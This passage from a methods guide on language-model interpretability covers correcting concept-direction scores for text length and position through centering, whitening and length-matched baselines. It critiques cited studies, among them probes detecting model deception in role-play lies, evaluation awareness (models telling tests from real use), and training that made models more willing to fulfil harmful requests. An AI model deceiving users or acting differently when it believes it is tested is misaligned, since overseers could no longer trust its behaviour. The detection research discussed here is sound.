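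Few texts may reach the late positions, and those that do can differ from the rest. Suppose half of the reference texts are 50-token chat messages with an average score of 1, and half are longer essays with an average score of 2. The position mean is 1.5 up to token 50 and 2 after that. Every centered score then drops by 0.5 at token 51, even though position has no effect on the raw scores. Reference texts of equal length avoid this problem, and both Dong and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used them.

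Smoothing the means across positions reduces noise, and Yu and colleagues did this with a sliding window of 100 positions. This probably distorts little in ordinary text, since Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's position means follow a smooth curve that about a dozen dimensions can describe. They found much rougher means in a small model trained on written-out additions. Smoothing should leave out the first few positions, and it should not mix template tokens with ordinary text, since template tokens need their own means. Because the means change quickly at early positions, bins that widen with position work better than bins of equal width.

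Neighboring activations are similar, so smoothing reduces noise less than it would if they were independent. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. If the scores in a window of 100 have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging them cuts the standard error by only 29%, compared with 90% for independent scores.

Position means estimated within the context window a model was trained on don't apply beyond it. Dong and colleagues found that the means at twice that length had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with those inside the window in Llama-3-8B, and 0.24 in Yi-9B. Settings that extend the window also change the means. In a TinyLlama model with rotary position embeddings, one such method stretched the means along the text by a factor of 2.05 when doubling the window and 3.75 when quadrupling it. Anyone who changes this setting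 has to estimate the means again.

### When the concept comes with the position

A position mean contains whatever the reference texts have in common at that position, including content, so it is risky to compute the means from the texts under study. Suppose that in case A all the long texts carry the concept and all the short ones are neutral. The mean score at the long position is then 5.4. Subtracting it removes the whole signal along with the offset, so the long concept text gets a centered score of 0, the same as the short neutral text.

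When the concept is partly correlated with text length, centering removes part of the signal. Suppose 90% of the long texts and 10% of the short texts carry the concept, with equal numbers of each length. The long position mean is 3.8 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 5.24, so a long concept text scores 0.16 and a long neutral one −1.44. For short texts, the scores are 1.44 and −0.16. Across both lengths together, the average gap between concept and neutral texts is 0.58, although it is still 1.6 within each length.

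This loss is avoidable if the texts are labeled. Regressing the raw score on the concept label, with a separate intercept for each position, recovers the full 1.6. Centering the scores and then comparing group averages gives the wrong difference because it adjusts the scores for position without also adjusting the labels. If every long text carries the concept, regression can't help because the data contain no long neutral texts for comparison. The only remedy is to add some from another source.

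Using a separate neutral corpus doesn't always solve the problem, because some concepts naturally occur at particular positions. Dong and colleagues describe their position vectors as independent of semantics, but this holds only if content in the reference texts is unrelated to position. Suppose a direction represents "this passage is a conclusion". In complete essays of 500 tokens, the last 50 tokens are usually a conclusion, so the means at those positions contain that concept, and centering cancels it in every essay that ends normally. If the reference texts are instead 500-token passages cut from longer documents at random points, a conclusion can appear at any position or not at all. Their means still include the effect of having many preceding tokens, but not the usual structure of an essay.

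Refusals are concentrated at the start of a response. If 30% of the reference responses are refusals and a refusal scores 1.6 above a compliant answer there, the refusals raise the mean at that position by 0.48. After the mean is subtracted, refusals score 1.12 and compliant answers score −0.48. The difference between responses at that token is unchanged, but a plot along the response would show compliant answers starting below zero and then rising to it, as if the model had been unusually willing at first. Using only compliant responses as the reference removes this artifact.

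Drift late in a conversation is the hardest of these cases because drift is itself a change with position. If the reference conversations drift as much as the ones under study, the centered score stays flat and hides a real change in the model's behavior. The reference conversations must be just as long but not drift (see the section on length-matched baselines). If no such conversations exist, reporting the raw trend with its possible causes is more honest than removing it by centering.

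### Comparisons at equal positions

Centering doesn't change the difference between two texts' scores when both are read at the same position t, because it subtracts the same number, v · μₜ, from each. It also doesn't change the difference between scores averaged over all tokens when the texts are of equal length, because it subtracts the same set of position means from both.

Many concept directions already come from comparisons of this kind. *Steering Awareness* (2025) takes the activation at the last token of a "Tell me about" prompt naming the concept, then subtracts the average last-token activation for 152 neutral words. But a concept name with several tokens shifts the last token a few positions later, which could matter in prompts this short because the mean activation changes fastest between positions near the start.

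Comparing scores at the same position removes the position offset only from that comparison. Scores still need centering before a threshold chosen on 20-token prompts can be applied to 200-token prompts. If the score is a cosine, centering can change the result even at equal positions, because subtracting μₜ changes each activation's norm by a different amount.

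## Whitening with the covariance of the activations

Per-position centering removes only what depends on a token's position. Whitening is more general. It uses the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together, to give less weight to directions with high variance. If length is a major source of variation among the reference texts, whitening discounts it without an explicit model of length. But whitening can also discount the concept being measured, and a covariance matrix for thousands of dimensions is hard to estimate.

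### From an elongated cloud to a score

Suppose there are only two coordinates, concept and position, and v = (0.8, 0.6). The reference texts have mean μ, with a standard deviation of 1 on the concept coordinate and 5 on the position coordinate. A text 2 units above the mean on concept has a raw score 1.6 above the mean. A text 5 units above the mean on position has a raw score 3.0 above the mean, although it is only one standard deviation away.

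Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the elongated cloud into a round one. Relative to μ, the two texts are now at (2, 0) and (0, 1). The same division turns v into (0.8, 0.12), so the scores become 1.6 and 0.12. If the coordinates vary together, the cloud is a tilted ellipse, and the division happens along the ellipse's own axes. With Σ for the covariance matrix, the general formula is

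whitened score = v · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)

Dividing both vectors by the standard deviation divides their dot product by the variance, which is why the formula contains Σ⁻¹. Apart from a constant, the result is an ordinary dot product of h with w = Σ⁻¹v.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the same matrix without a concept direction:

distance = √((h − μ) · Σ⁻¹(h − μ))

This distance measures how unusual an activation is, but it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the activation contains more or less of a concept. For example, a text 2 units above average on the concept and one 2 units below both have a distance of 2, while their whitened scores are 1.6 and −1.6.

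If v is the difference of means between two classes and Σ is the covariance within them, w is the direction found by linear discriminant analysis. It maximizes the squared concept gap relative to the variance within the classes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score has a higher AUROC if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

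### The running example after whitening

In case A, the short and long texts of each class differ by (0, 4, 10). The within-class covariance therefore has a variance of 4 on the position coordinate, 25 on the third coordinate, a covariance of 10 between the two, and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has no inverse, so we add a ridge, a small positive number on every diagonal entry. With a ridge of 1,

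Σ⁻¹v = (0.8, 0.52, −0.2)

The table also shows a diagonal version, which ignores the covariance between coordinates, and a version with the total covariance, computed on the pooled concept and neutral texts. All versions use a ridge of 1. The scores are w · h, without subtracting μ, because subtracting it would only shift each column by a constant.

| Case A | Raw | Diagonal, within-class | Full, within-class | Full, total |
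|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short neutral | 1.4 | 0.92 | −0.68 | −1.08 |
| Short concept | 3.0 | 2.52 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Long neutral | 3.8 | 1.40 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Long concept | 5.4 | 3.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Shift with length | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Concept gap | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The full within-class version nearly eliminates the length shift and keeps the whole gap. Most of this reduction comes from the weight of −0.2 on the third coordinate, which has zero weight in v. Position and the third coordinate rise together as texts get longer, so the third coordinate predicts how much position has added to the score. Length adds 0.52 × 4 = 2.08 through position and subtracts 0.2 × 10 = 2.00 through the third coordinate.

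Whitening with the full covariance makes the score depend on a coordinate that doesn't affect the raw score. If a short concept text has a third coordinate of 15 instead of 10 because of its topic, its whitened score falls from 0.92 to −0.08, while its raw score stays at 3.0. The length correction works only if the two coordinates vary together as they did in the reference texts. Diagonal whitening removes 80% of the length effect instead of 97%, but it never puts weight on a coordinate that v ignores.

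### The norm still multiplies the score

The whitened score w · h is linear in h, so doubling an activation doubles its score. In Case B, with that case's own within-class covariance and a ridge of 1, the concept gap doubles from 1.22 for short texts to 2.45 for long ones, as it does in the raw scores.

The whitened cosine also divides by the lengths of the two whitened vectors:

whitened cosine = v · Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (√(v · Σ⁻¹v) × √((h − μ) · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)))

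The last factor is the Mahalanobis distance, and dividing by it cancels any factor that multiplies h − μ. In case B, length scales h itself, so the cancellation is exact only if μ is zero or is the position mean, which grows by the same factor.

In case A, subtracting the average neutral activation, (1, 3, 15), gives whitened cosines of −0.04 and 0.72 for the short neutral and concept texts, and 0.04 and 0.75 for the long ones. The gap between neutral and concept texts is only 6% smaller for the long texts. After the same subtraction, the plain cosines are −0.22 and 0.07 for the short texts and 0.22 and 0.49 for the long ones, so the long neutral text scores higher than the short concept text. The whitened cosine is also diluted less, because the third coordinate, where length adds the most, has less weight in the denominator.

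### Which texts supply the covariance

Whitening can discount only the variation that its reference texts contain. If all the reference texts in case A were short, the within-class covariance would be zero, w would equal v, and the length shift would stay at 2.4. If one in ten were long, rather than half, the shift would be 0.21. The reference texts should therefore cover the lengths of the texts to be scored, though not necessarily in equal numbers.

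A within-class covariance needs labeled texts. It leaves out the difference between the class means, so whitening doesn't treat a concept that separates the classes as noise. This method can fail if length and concept coincide. If all concept texts are long and all neutral texts are short, length doesn't vary within either class, and whitening leaves its effect in the score.

The total covariance includes the difference between the classes. In the example, this raises the concept coordinate's diagonal entry from 1 to 2 and halves the gap. A formula in Sadeghi and Becker implies that the ranking doesn't change if v is the difference of means of the same texts, because switching from the within-class to the total covariance then multiplies the whole vector w by one number. In the example, however, v came from other texts and includes position, so the total covariance shrinks the concept part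 of w but not the rest, and the length shift doubles relative to the gap.

Estimating the covariance from a neutral corpus requires no labels and works well for a concept that ordinary texts rarely contain. It works less well for sentiment, which varies widely across ordinary texts. Their activations therefore have high variance along the sentiment direction, and whitening shrinks the signal much as it does with the total covariance.

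The reference activations should also come from the same kind of token as the scored ones. They must exclude first-token outliers, because a token with 14 times the usual norm can contribute 196 times as much to a variance as a typical token.

### More dimensions than samples

A covariance matrix for a model with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An estimate from n texts has a rank of at most n − 1, so with a few hundred texts, the estimated variance is exactly zero in most directions, even though the activations of new texts vary along them.

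The covariance estimate improves slowly with more data. Even with ten times as many independent samples as dimensions, directions with equal true variances will have estimated variances ranging from about 0.47 to 1.73 times the true value, according to standard random-matrix theory. Using many tokens from each text adds fewer independent samples than the token count suggests.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used whitening with far fewer samples than dimensions. They found that training Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on harmless mathematics, code and reasoning data made the models more likely to fulfill harmful requests. To look for a cause, they computed one direction from incorrect to correct reasoning and another from compliance to refusal, and measured the whitened cosine between them. It was negative from layer 10 onward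 in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. They interpret this as evidence that better reasoning pushes activations away from safe behavior.

Their covariance came from 600 activations, half from harmful prompts and half from harmless ones, with a ridge of 0.001. Its rank before adding the ridge is at most 599, and the models have 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions, so at least 1,449 and 2,985 directions have no measured variance. Inverting the ridge gives each of these directions a weight of 1,000, compared with about 1 for a direction with a measured variance of 1. If the measured variances are all 1 and a unit vector has 1% of its squared norm in the unmeasured directions, that 1% accounts for 91% of its squared norm after whitening.

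The whitened cosine could therefore be close to a plain cosine taken within the directions that the 600 prompts didn't cover. Zhu and colleagues note that the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, stayed below 400,000. This bound protects the calculation from rounding errors but doesn't make up for missing samples.

Another problem is that the 600 activations come from the ends of prompts, while both directions come from the ends of responses. The reasoning direction contrasts reference solutions with the model's own wrong answers, which can differ in length and style as well as correctness, and activations from prompt ends contain no information about how response length varies. The consistent negative sign is unlikely to be chance, since the cosine between two random directions in 1,449 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.026. But we can't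 rely on whitening to have removed the irrelevant causes here. Repeating the calculation with several ridges, and with the plain cosine, would show how much the result depends on the unmeasured directions.

A fixed ridge also regularizes some models much more strongly than others. Sadeghi and Becker express the ridge in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B at the layers they study. A ridge of 0.001 is therefore about a tenth of τ in Llama, but at most a four-millionth of τ in Gemma.

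A ridge λ is equivalent, up to an overall factor, to shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a round one of the same total variance:

(1 − γ)Σ + γτI, with γ = λ/(λ + τ)

I is the identity matrix. At λ = τ, the two parts have equal weight. A very large ridge makes w parallel to v, so whitening does nothing. In case A, τ is 9.67. The length shift is 5% of the concept gap with a ridge of 1, 38% with a ridge of τ, and 150% without whitening.

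In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiments, the best ridge for telling concept texts from neutral ones was between about 0.3τ and 3τ. With short prompts about sentiment, it rose to 32τ in Llama. A ridge of τ is therefore a sensible starting point, but the final choice should come from held-out texts that cover the full range of lengths.

LayerNorm outputs have zero variance along the inverse-gain vector, however many texts you sample. A ridge gives this direction a large weight, but the weight only adds a constant to the score, and subtracting μ removes that constant.

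### Outlier coordinates and diagonal scaling

A few very large coordinates can dominate a difference of means. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and no connection to the concept, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and a true gap of 2. With 20 texts in each set, the two averages of the large coordinate will typically differ by about 316 by chance. The difference vector is then roughly (2, 316), which points almost entirely along noise. Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives (2, 0.0003), which points along the concept.

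Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, correct for this with a diagonal covariance. They compare language models' numerical ratings of their own states, such as happiness or focus, with concept directions for those states. To build each direction, they average activations over responses to 20 to 24 questions under each of two opposite system prompts. They subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its average variance within the two sets of responses, and scale the result to norm 1.

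With only 20 to 24 responses in each set, a full covariance matrix can't be estimated reliably, because the estimate would have rank at most 46. The variance of each coordinate is much easier to estimate. Its relative standard error is 21% to 23% for normally distributed data, which is small when variances differ by factors of thousands.

In Gemma 3, where one coordinate holds a large share of the activation variance, the separation between opposite states collapsed or reversed over whole ranges of layers without the scaling. With it, all 32 combinations of model and state separated 40 held-out texts in the intended direction, with average gaps of 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations at the chosen layers. Martorell and Bianchi chose those layers on the same texts, so the gaps are optimistic, but this doesn't explain why the unscaled directions failed across many layers. Outside Gemma, they needed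 the scaling for only one direction, interest versus boredom in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Large coordinates also distort comparisons between directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in a base model and in a version trained on a stronger model's reasoning. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family, the raw cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 (angles of 51 to 8 degrees) across eight splits of the data, even though any two splits shared six of their seven groups of training prompts. Part of this range may be due to one split that used the model's last layer, where the activations had already gone through the final RMSNorm.

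Tsatsos attributes the instability of the raw cosines to the few very large coordinates and doesn't interpret those cosines. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave far more stable results. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the chosen layers and 0.025 at any layer. This suggests that a diagonal scaling can probably be reused after a model has had more training.

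Such scaling doesn't ensure that a threshold will work on new texts, though. Tsatsos trained classifiers on standardized activations and set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original collection. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another collection. The units of a whitened score come from the reference texts and may not suit a new set of texts.

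Diagonal scaling depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its activations. It works well on a nuisance confined to a few coordinates, such as Gemma's outlier, but much less well on one spread over thousands, as position information seems to be. A reasonable compromise is to scale the coordinates first and then whiten with the full covariance plus a ridge. Scaling first also keeps a single large coordinate from dominating τ. If one coordinate has 90% of the total variance, the variances of the others average only about τ/10, so a ridge of τ is much larger than most of them and whitening does little except suppress the outlier.

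### The causal inner product

A different covariance matrix comes from the model's unembedding matrix, which contains one vector γ for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of γ with the final activation is that token's logit, which is used to compute its probability. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed an inner product based on Cov(γ), the covariance of these vectors over the vocabulary. They called it causal because it should make two concepts perpendicular if one can change without changing the other, as with a word's gender and its capitalization.

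Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, describe the construction. Between two unembedding vectors, the product uses Cov(γ)⁻¹. Between two activations it uses Cov(γ) itself, because logits are dot products of activations with unembedding vectors, and stretching one space requires shrinking the other to keep them unchanged. The corresponding projection score is

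v · Cov(γ)h

so Σ in the whitened score is the inverse of Cov(γ). Code that multiplies a concept direction in activation space by Cov(γ)⁻¹ has the matrix the wrong way round.

This score equals the covariance, over all tokens in the vocabulary, between the logit changes that v and h produce. It gives more weight to directions with a large effect on the next-token prediction. That may be useful for studying outputs, but it doesn't correct for length, because Cov(γ) contains no information about how activations vary from text to text. The theory also concerns the activation just before the output step, so applying it in middle layers needs separate justification.

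Nguyen and Leng found that concept directions in Llama-2 chat models hardly changed when they used this geometry. However, close agreement is expected, because their method divides the difference between the two examples in each pair by its norm and then sums the results. The choice of geometry affects only the norms, so it changes how much each pair counts but doesn't reweight the coordinates of the resulting direction.

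Their other evidence is more informative. The singular values of the centered token-embedding matrix lay in a narrow range in the 7B and 13B models, and the variances are proportional to the squares of these values. This suggests that Cov(γ) is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, in which case using it would change most scores little. But their plot leaves out the top and bottom 1% of the values, about 40 directions at each end in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

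### Reading directions and steering directions

Whitening can make a direction much better for reading a concept but worse for steering a model by adding the direction to its activations. Sadeghi and Becker tested both uses in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They varied the ridge from 0.001τ to 1,000τ and included the plain difference of means as the end point.

For reading, the best whitened directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. This is strong evidence for whitening with a well-chosen ridge, even with fewer samples than dimensions. The held-out texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, so the improvement may not carry over to other sources. The results also don't show how much of the removed variation was due to length.

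For steering, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. Their main experiments used different texts for reading and steering, and a second set of experiments used matching texts. The table gives the steering effect of the direction with a ridge of τ, divided by the effect of the plain difference.

| Concept | Model | Different texts | Matching texts |
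|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matching texts, the whitened direction steered at most about half as strongly as the plain one in five of the six combinations. The exception was truthfulness in Gemma, where removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the plain direction's effect from 0.56 to 0.19.

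In the running example, the −0.2 in w cancels the effect of length on the score, but adding w to an activation also lowers its third coordinate, where concept and neutral texts don't differ. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering effects by assuming that only the part of an added vector along the difference of means affects behavior. Whitened directions had a cosine of just 0.25 to 0.46 with that difference, and the limit on side effects allowed them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Across the range of ridges, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00.

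*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the difference of means steered better overall than a discriminant direction, and suggests that the covariance estimate needed many more samples. A shortage of samples can't fully explain the weaker steering, because in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments the same covariance estimate weakened steering but greatly improved reading.

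The plain difference isn't always the best steering direction either. When reading and steering used different texts, directions with a ridge of 10τ or more steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the plain difference. With matching texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For a third concept, whether the model could answer a question, the whitened direction steered about as well as the plain one in Qwen and Gemma. The safest choice is to keep two vectors, w for scoring texts and v for steering, and to test w separately before adding it to a model's activations.

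## Comparing with baseline prompts of the same length

Unlike the earlier corrections, which change the activation or the direction, a matched baseline changes what each score is compared with. For each text, you find or write a neutral text with the same number of tokens and the same template, read both scores at the same position, and report the difference. This requires no position means or covariance matrix. But two texts of equal length can still differ in many ways, and making their lengths equal can introduce new differences.

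### What the difference removes

Subtracting a neutral score from a concept score at the same length cancels an offset but leaves a scale effect in the difference, as in the gap test described earlier. The running example shows both results and comparisons at unequal lengths.

| Difference in raw score | Case A (offset) | Case B (scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Short concept − short neutral | 1.6 | 1.6 |
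| Long concept − long neutral | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Long concept − short neutral | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Short concept − long neutral | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Matching the baseline's length gives the right sign in every comparison. In case B, though, the difference is still twice as large for long texts as for short ones, so its size isn't comparable across lengths.

Per-position centering gives the same numbers here, but in practice a matched baseline can also cancel what the template, system prompt and topic add to the score, if both texts share them.

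Subtracting a baseline score adds noise, because the baseline text has its own random variation. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, subtracting one unrelated baseline raises it to 1.13, and subtracting the average of ten raises it only to 0.84. A closely paired baseline can lower it. If the two texts share a topic and their scores have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.8 × √(2(1 − ρ)), or 0.51 for ρ = 0.8. When ρ is above 0.5, subtracting one paired baseline leaves less variation than subtracting even a perfectly known average.

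### What to match

Baseline prompts should match in token count rather than character count, because the number of tokens determines the readout's position, how many earlier tokens it can attend to, and how many scores go into an average. Texts with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. A 248-character text has 62 tokens at four characters per token, but about 83 at three. Numbers, code and many languages other than English tend to have fewer characters per token than English prose. Tokens should be counted with the tokenizer of the model under study, after the chat template has been added.

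As with position means, responses need matching on two counts, the length of the prompt and the length of the response.

Prompts with equal token counts can differ in the length of the answer the model is about to give. In *How Much is Left?*, a probe on the last prompt token of math problems predicted the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with an average error of 42.3 tokens. Predictions from the prompt's words and length had an error of 50.5, and always guessing the median had an error of 58.7. For a concept like refusal, the difference in scores between harmful and harmless prompts of the same length may partly reflect planned answer length, because harmful prompts often get a short refusal while harmless ones get a long answer. Adding harmless prompts that ask for a short answer would help separate refusal from planned answer length.

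### Cutting, padding and rewriting

The simplest way to match the lengths of two texts is to cut off the end of the longer one. In a model with a causal mask, this doesn't change the activations of the remaining tokens, so an average over response tokens can be taken over the first n scores without running the model again. Truncation fails if the concept tends to appear late in the text. It also works poorly for last-token readouts, because the short text ends with a complete sentence and the truncated one may stop in the middle of a phrase. In a chat prompt, tokens should be cut only from the user's message, because the template tokens after it have to stay, and the cut must not remove the question.

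Padding the shorter text with neutral filler keeps all of its content, but the filler's own scores change the average. Suppose a 20-token neutral text has an average score of 1.4, and 80 filler tokens have an average of 0.4. The padded text then averages 0.6, and a concept text with a score of 3.0 appears to be 2.4 above its baseline instead of 1.6. Leaving the filler tokens out of the average avoids this, although later tokens still attend to them.

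Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used filler in a study of deception that measured residual rank rather than a projection. Residual rank is computed from a matrix of a text's activations, with one row per token. It is the share of the sum of the singular values that remains after excluding the eight largest. A text with eight tokens or fewer has a residual rank of zero whatever its content, so the measure depends directly on length.

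Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 20 geography questions twice, once honestly and once falsely under a longer role-play instruction. Nyoma padded the start of the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens until the token counts matched. The padding raised the honest average from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies, and lowered the lie-to-honest ratio from 1.489 to 1.326. The lie still had the higher rank in all 20 pairs.

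Padding removed about a quarter of the gap, and a result of 20 out of 20 is very unlikely to be chance. Nyoma concludes that the remaining gap comes from deception, not length. This conclusion is too strong. Repeated tokens probably have similar activations, so they add rows to the matrix but few new directions. Ordinary prose of the same length might have raised the honest rank further. The lie prompts also contained a fiction game that the honest prompts lacked.

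Another of Nyoma's experiments has a better baseline, with two prompts of nearly equal length. One had the models mislead the user in a bluffing game, and the control asked them to help a teammate with the same question. The lie had the higher rank in all 24 pairs from Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 from Phi-3-mini. Telling the models to hide the lie raised the rank further, but that instruction also made the prompt longer, and Nyoma doesn't attribute the increase to concealment alone.

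A third method is to have a language model rewrite the neutral text to the required length. The result reads more naturally than filler, but the token count needs checking, and the model may add or drop content. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to turn chat messages into benchmark questions, to change their format rather than their length. Some rewrites included unrequested answers. A probe for test-like prompts flagged 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before these answers were removed, and 94% to 95% afterward. If rewriting is necessary, rewriting both the concept texts and the neutral ones is safer, so that the rewriting style isn't a difference between them.

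### Matching whole sets of texts

With a large collection of texts, you can match lengths without editing by dividing the range of lengths into bins and drawing equal numbers of concept and neutral texts from each bin. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-0.6B that separates reasoning problems from factual questions. The first version compared one set of math problems with one set of factual questions, and token count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing texts of nearly identical length left only 20 examples. Nabi then added two more datasets and matched in bins 10 tokens wide, which gave 200 texts of each kind.

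After matching, token count alone still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.66. If lengths in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, this corresponds to a remaining difference in mean length of about 0.6 standard deviations. A bin can contain equal numbers of prompts from each group without matching their lengths. In a bin from 20 to 29 tokens, the factual questions could average 22 tokens and the reasoning problems 27. That difference would hardly matter at 500 tokens, but position information is strongest at the start of a text. Bins should therefore be narrow for short texts, and the result should be checked with a length-only classifier.

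The best single direction reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the matched set, so the remaining length difference can't explain all of its performance. But a classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.99, so even after matching on length, the vocabulary was almost as informative as the activations.

Pairs with exactly equal token counts give a stricter test. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) used them to test whether sentence embeddings contain the number of propositions in a sentence. Over all sentences, token count alone correlated at 0.81 with the number of propositions, higher than two of the three probes. After adjustment for token count, the probes still correlated at 0.40 to 0.49. CPIDR, a rule-based proposition counter, scored 0.416 on the exact-length pairs, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so its apparent performance had come from length.

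Devbunova's main experiment, on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use), shows how much can remain after length matching. Researchers often look for this ability with a probe that separates benchmark questions from chat messages. In this experiment, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113. Devbunova divided the lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers of questions and messages from each bin, which left 1,076 of each. The bins were based on characters, so the token counts may still have differed.

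A probe trained on these two sets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated them almost perfectly. Devbunova then applied it to chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions and to opening lines from a dialogue test, used as a proxy for evaluation in a conversational format. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of texts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

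| Texts | First probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions (evaluation) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue-test lines (evaluation) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages (ordinary use) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions (ordinary use) | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe clearly tracked the format. Rewriting chat messages in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the tone wasn't responsible.

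The second probe's success is harder to interpret because length matching covered only the first contrast. The rewritten chat messages were somewhat longer than the benchmark questions, and the dialogue lines were shorter than the chat messages. The ordinary-use texts were therefore longer than the evaluation texts within each format, so the probe could have used length to distinguish them. It could also have learned to recognize the sources, since all the dialogue lines came from one dataset.

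A score that separates two sets of texts in a fair comparison may still rank individual texts incorrectly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with peak AUROCs above 0.70 in six models, but the absolute correlation between probe scores and a judge's scores for individual prompts stayed below 0.19.

### Regression when matching is impossible

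If the two sets barely overlap in length, or there are too few texts to discard any, a regression can estimate what a neutral text of the required length would have scored:

baseline(n) = β₀ + β₂ × log n

Here n is the token count. The fit should use only neutral texts, so that a concept more common in long texts doesn't affect the slope. The corrected score is the text's score minus baseline(n).

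Whether the baseline is logarithmic or linear in text length can matter. Suppose the short and long texts in case A have 20 and 200 tokens. For a 60-token text, the logarithmic baseline is 2.55 and the linear baseline is 1.93. The difference of 0.6 is more than a third of the concept gap. Measuring neutral texts at several lengths can show which curve fits. Beyond the longest neutral text, the baseline is an extrapolation.

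Regression can also correct the activations themselves. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) regressed each activation coordinate on prompt length and subtracted the predicted value. This lowered the AUROC of a probe that predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests from 0.881 to 0.842. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better, so prompt length can't be the main source of the probe's performance.

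*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) instead found the single direction that best predicts length in OLMo 3.1 32B and projected it out before building a probe for specious methodology. The probe's average AUROC on new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.49 in one subject area and 0.94 in another because the templates had unequal lengths, a problem that length-matched templates would have avoided.

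Regressing each coordinate on length and subtracting the fitted part leaves no linear relation between any projection and length in the texts used for the fit. Removing the direction that best predicts length doesn't guarantee this, because activations can still change with length along other directions. Projecting out a single direction removes the linear relation only if the average activation moves along that direction as texts get longer.

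### Baselines for questions

Matching the template matters most clearly in Martorell and Bianchi's experiments on how models rate their own states. After each turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They read the concept's score at the token where the answer begins and compared it with the score at the same kind of token after the user's real next message. The question moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations.

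Asking how long the model's last response had been, using the same template, also moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The shift after a question about feelings therefore does not by itself show that asking a model about its feelings changes them. Averaged over the eight models, little of that shift remains after subtracting this baseline.

| Concept | Question about the concept | Question about length | Difference |
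|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 | 0.04 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 | −0.04 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 | 0.34 |
| Impulsivity | 2.96 | 2.74 | 0.22 |

Some models had larger differences. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the question about happiness lowered the wellbeing score by 2.1 standard deviations and the length question by 3.0. On average, though, all six kinds of question moved each concept's score in the same direction, so most of the shift seems to come from their shared format. One possible cause is the planned answer, since every question asked for a single digit, while the user's real messages called for several sentences.

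Across conversations, the wellbeing score still tracked happiness ratings more closely after the happiness question than after the length question. A score one standard deviation higher went with a happiness rating 0.33 standard deviations higher after the happiness question, but only 0.07 higher after the length question. So even when a matched baseline shows that an average shift isn't specific to the concept, the two prompts may put the model in different states.

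### Baselines for conversations

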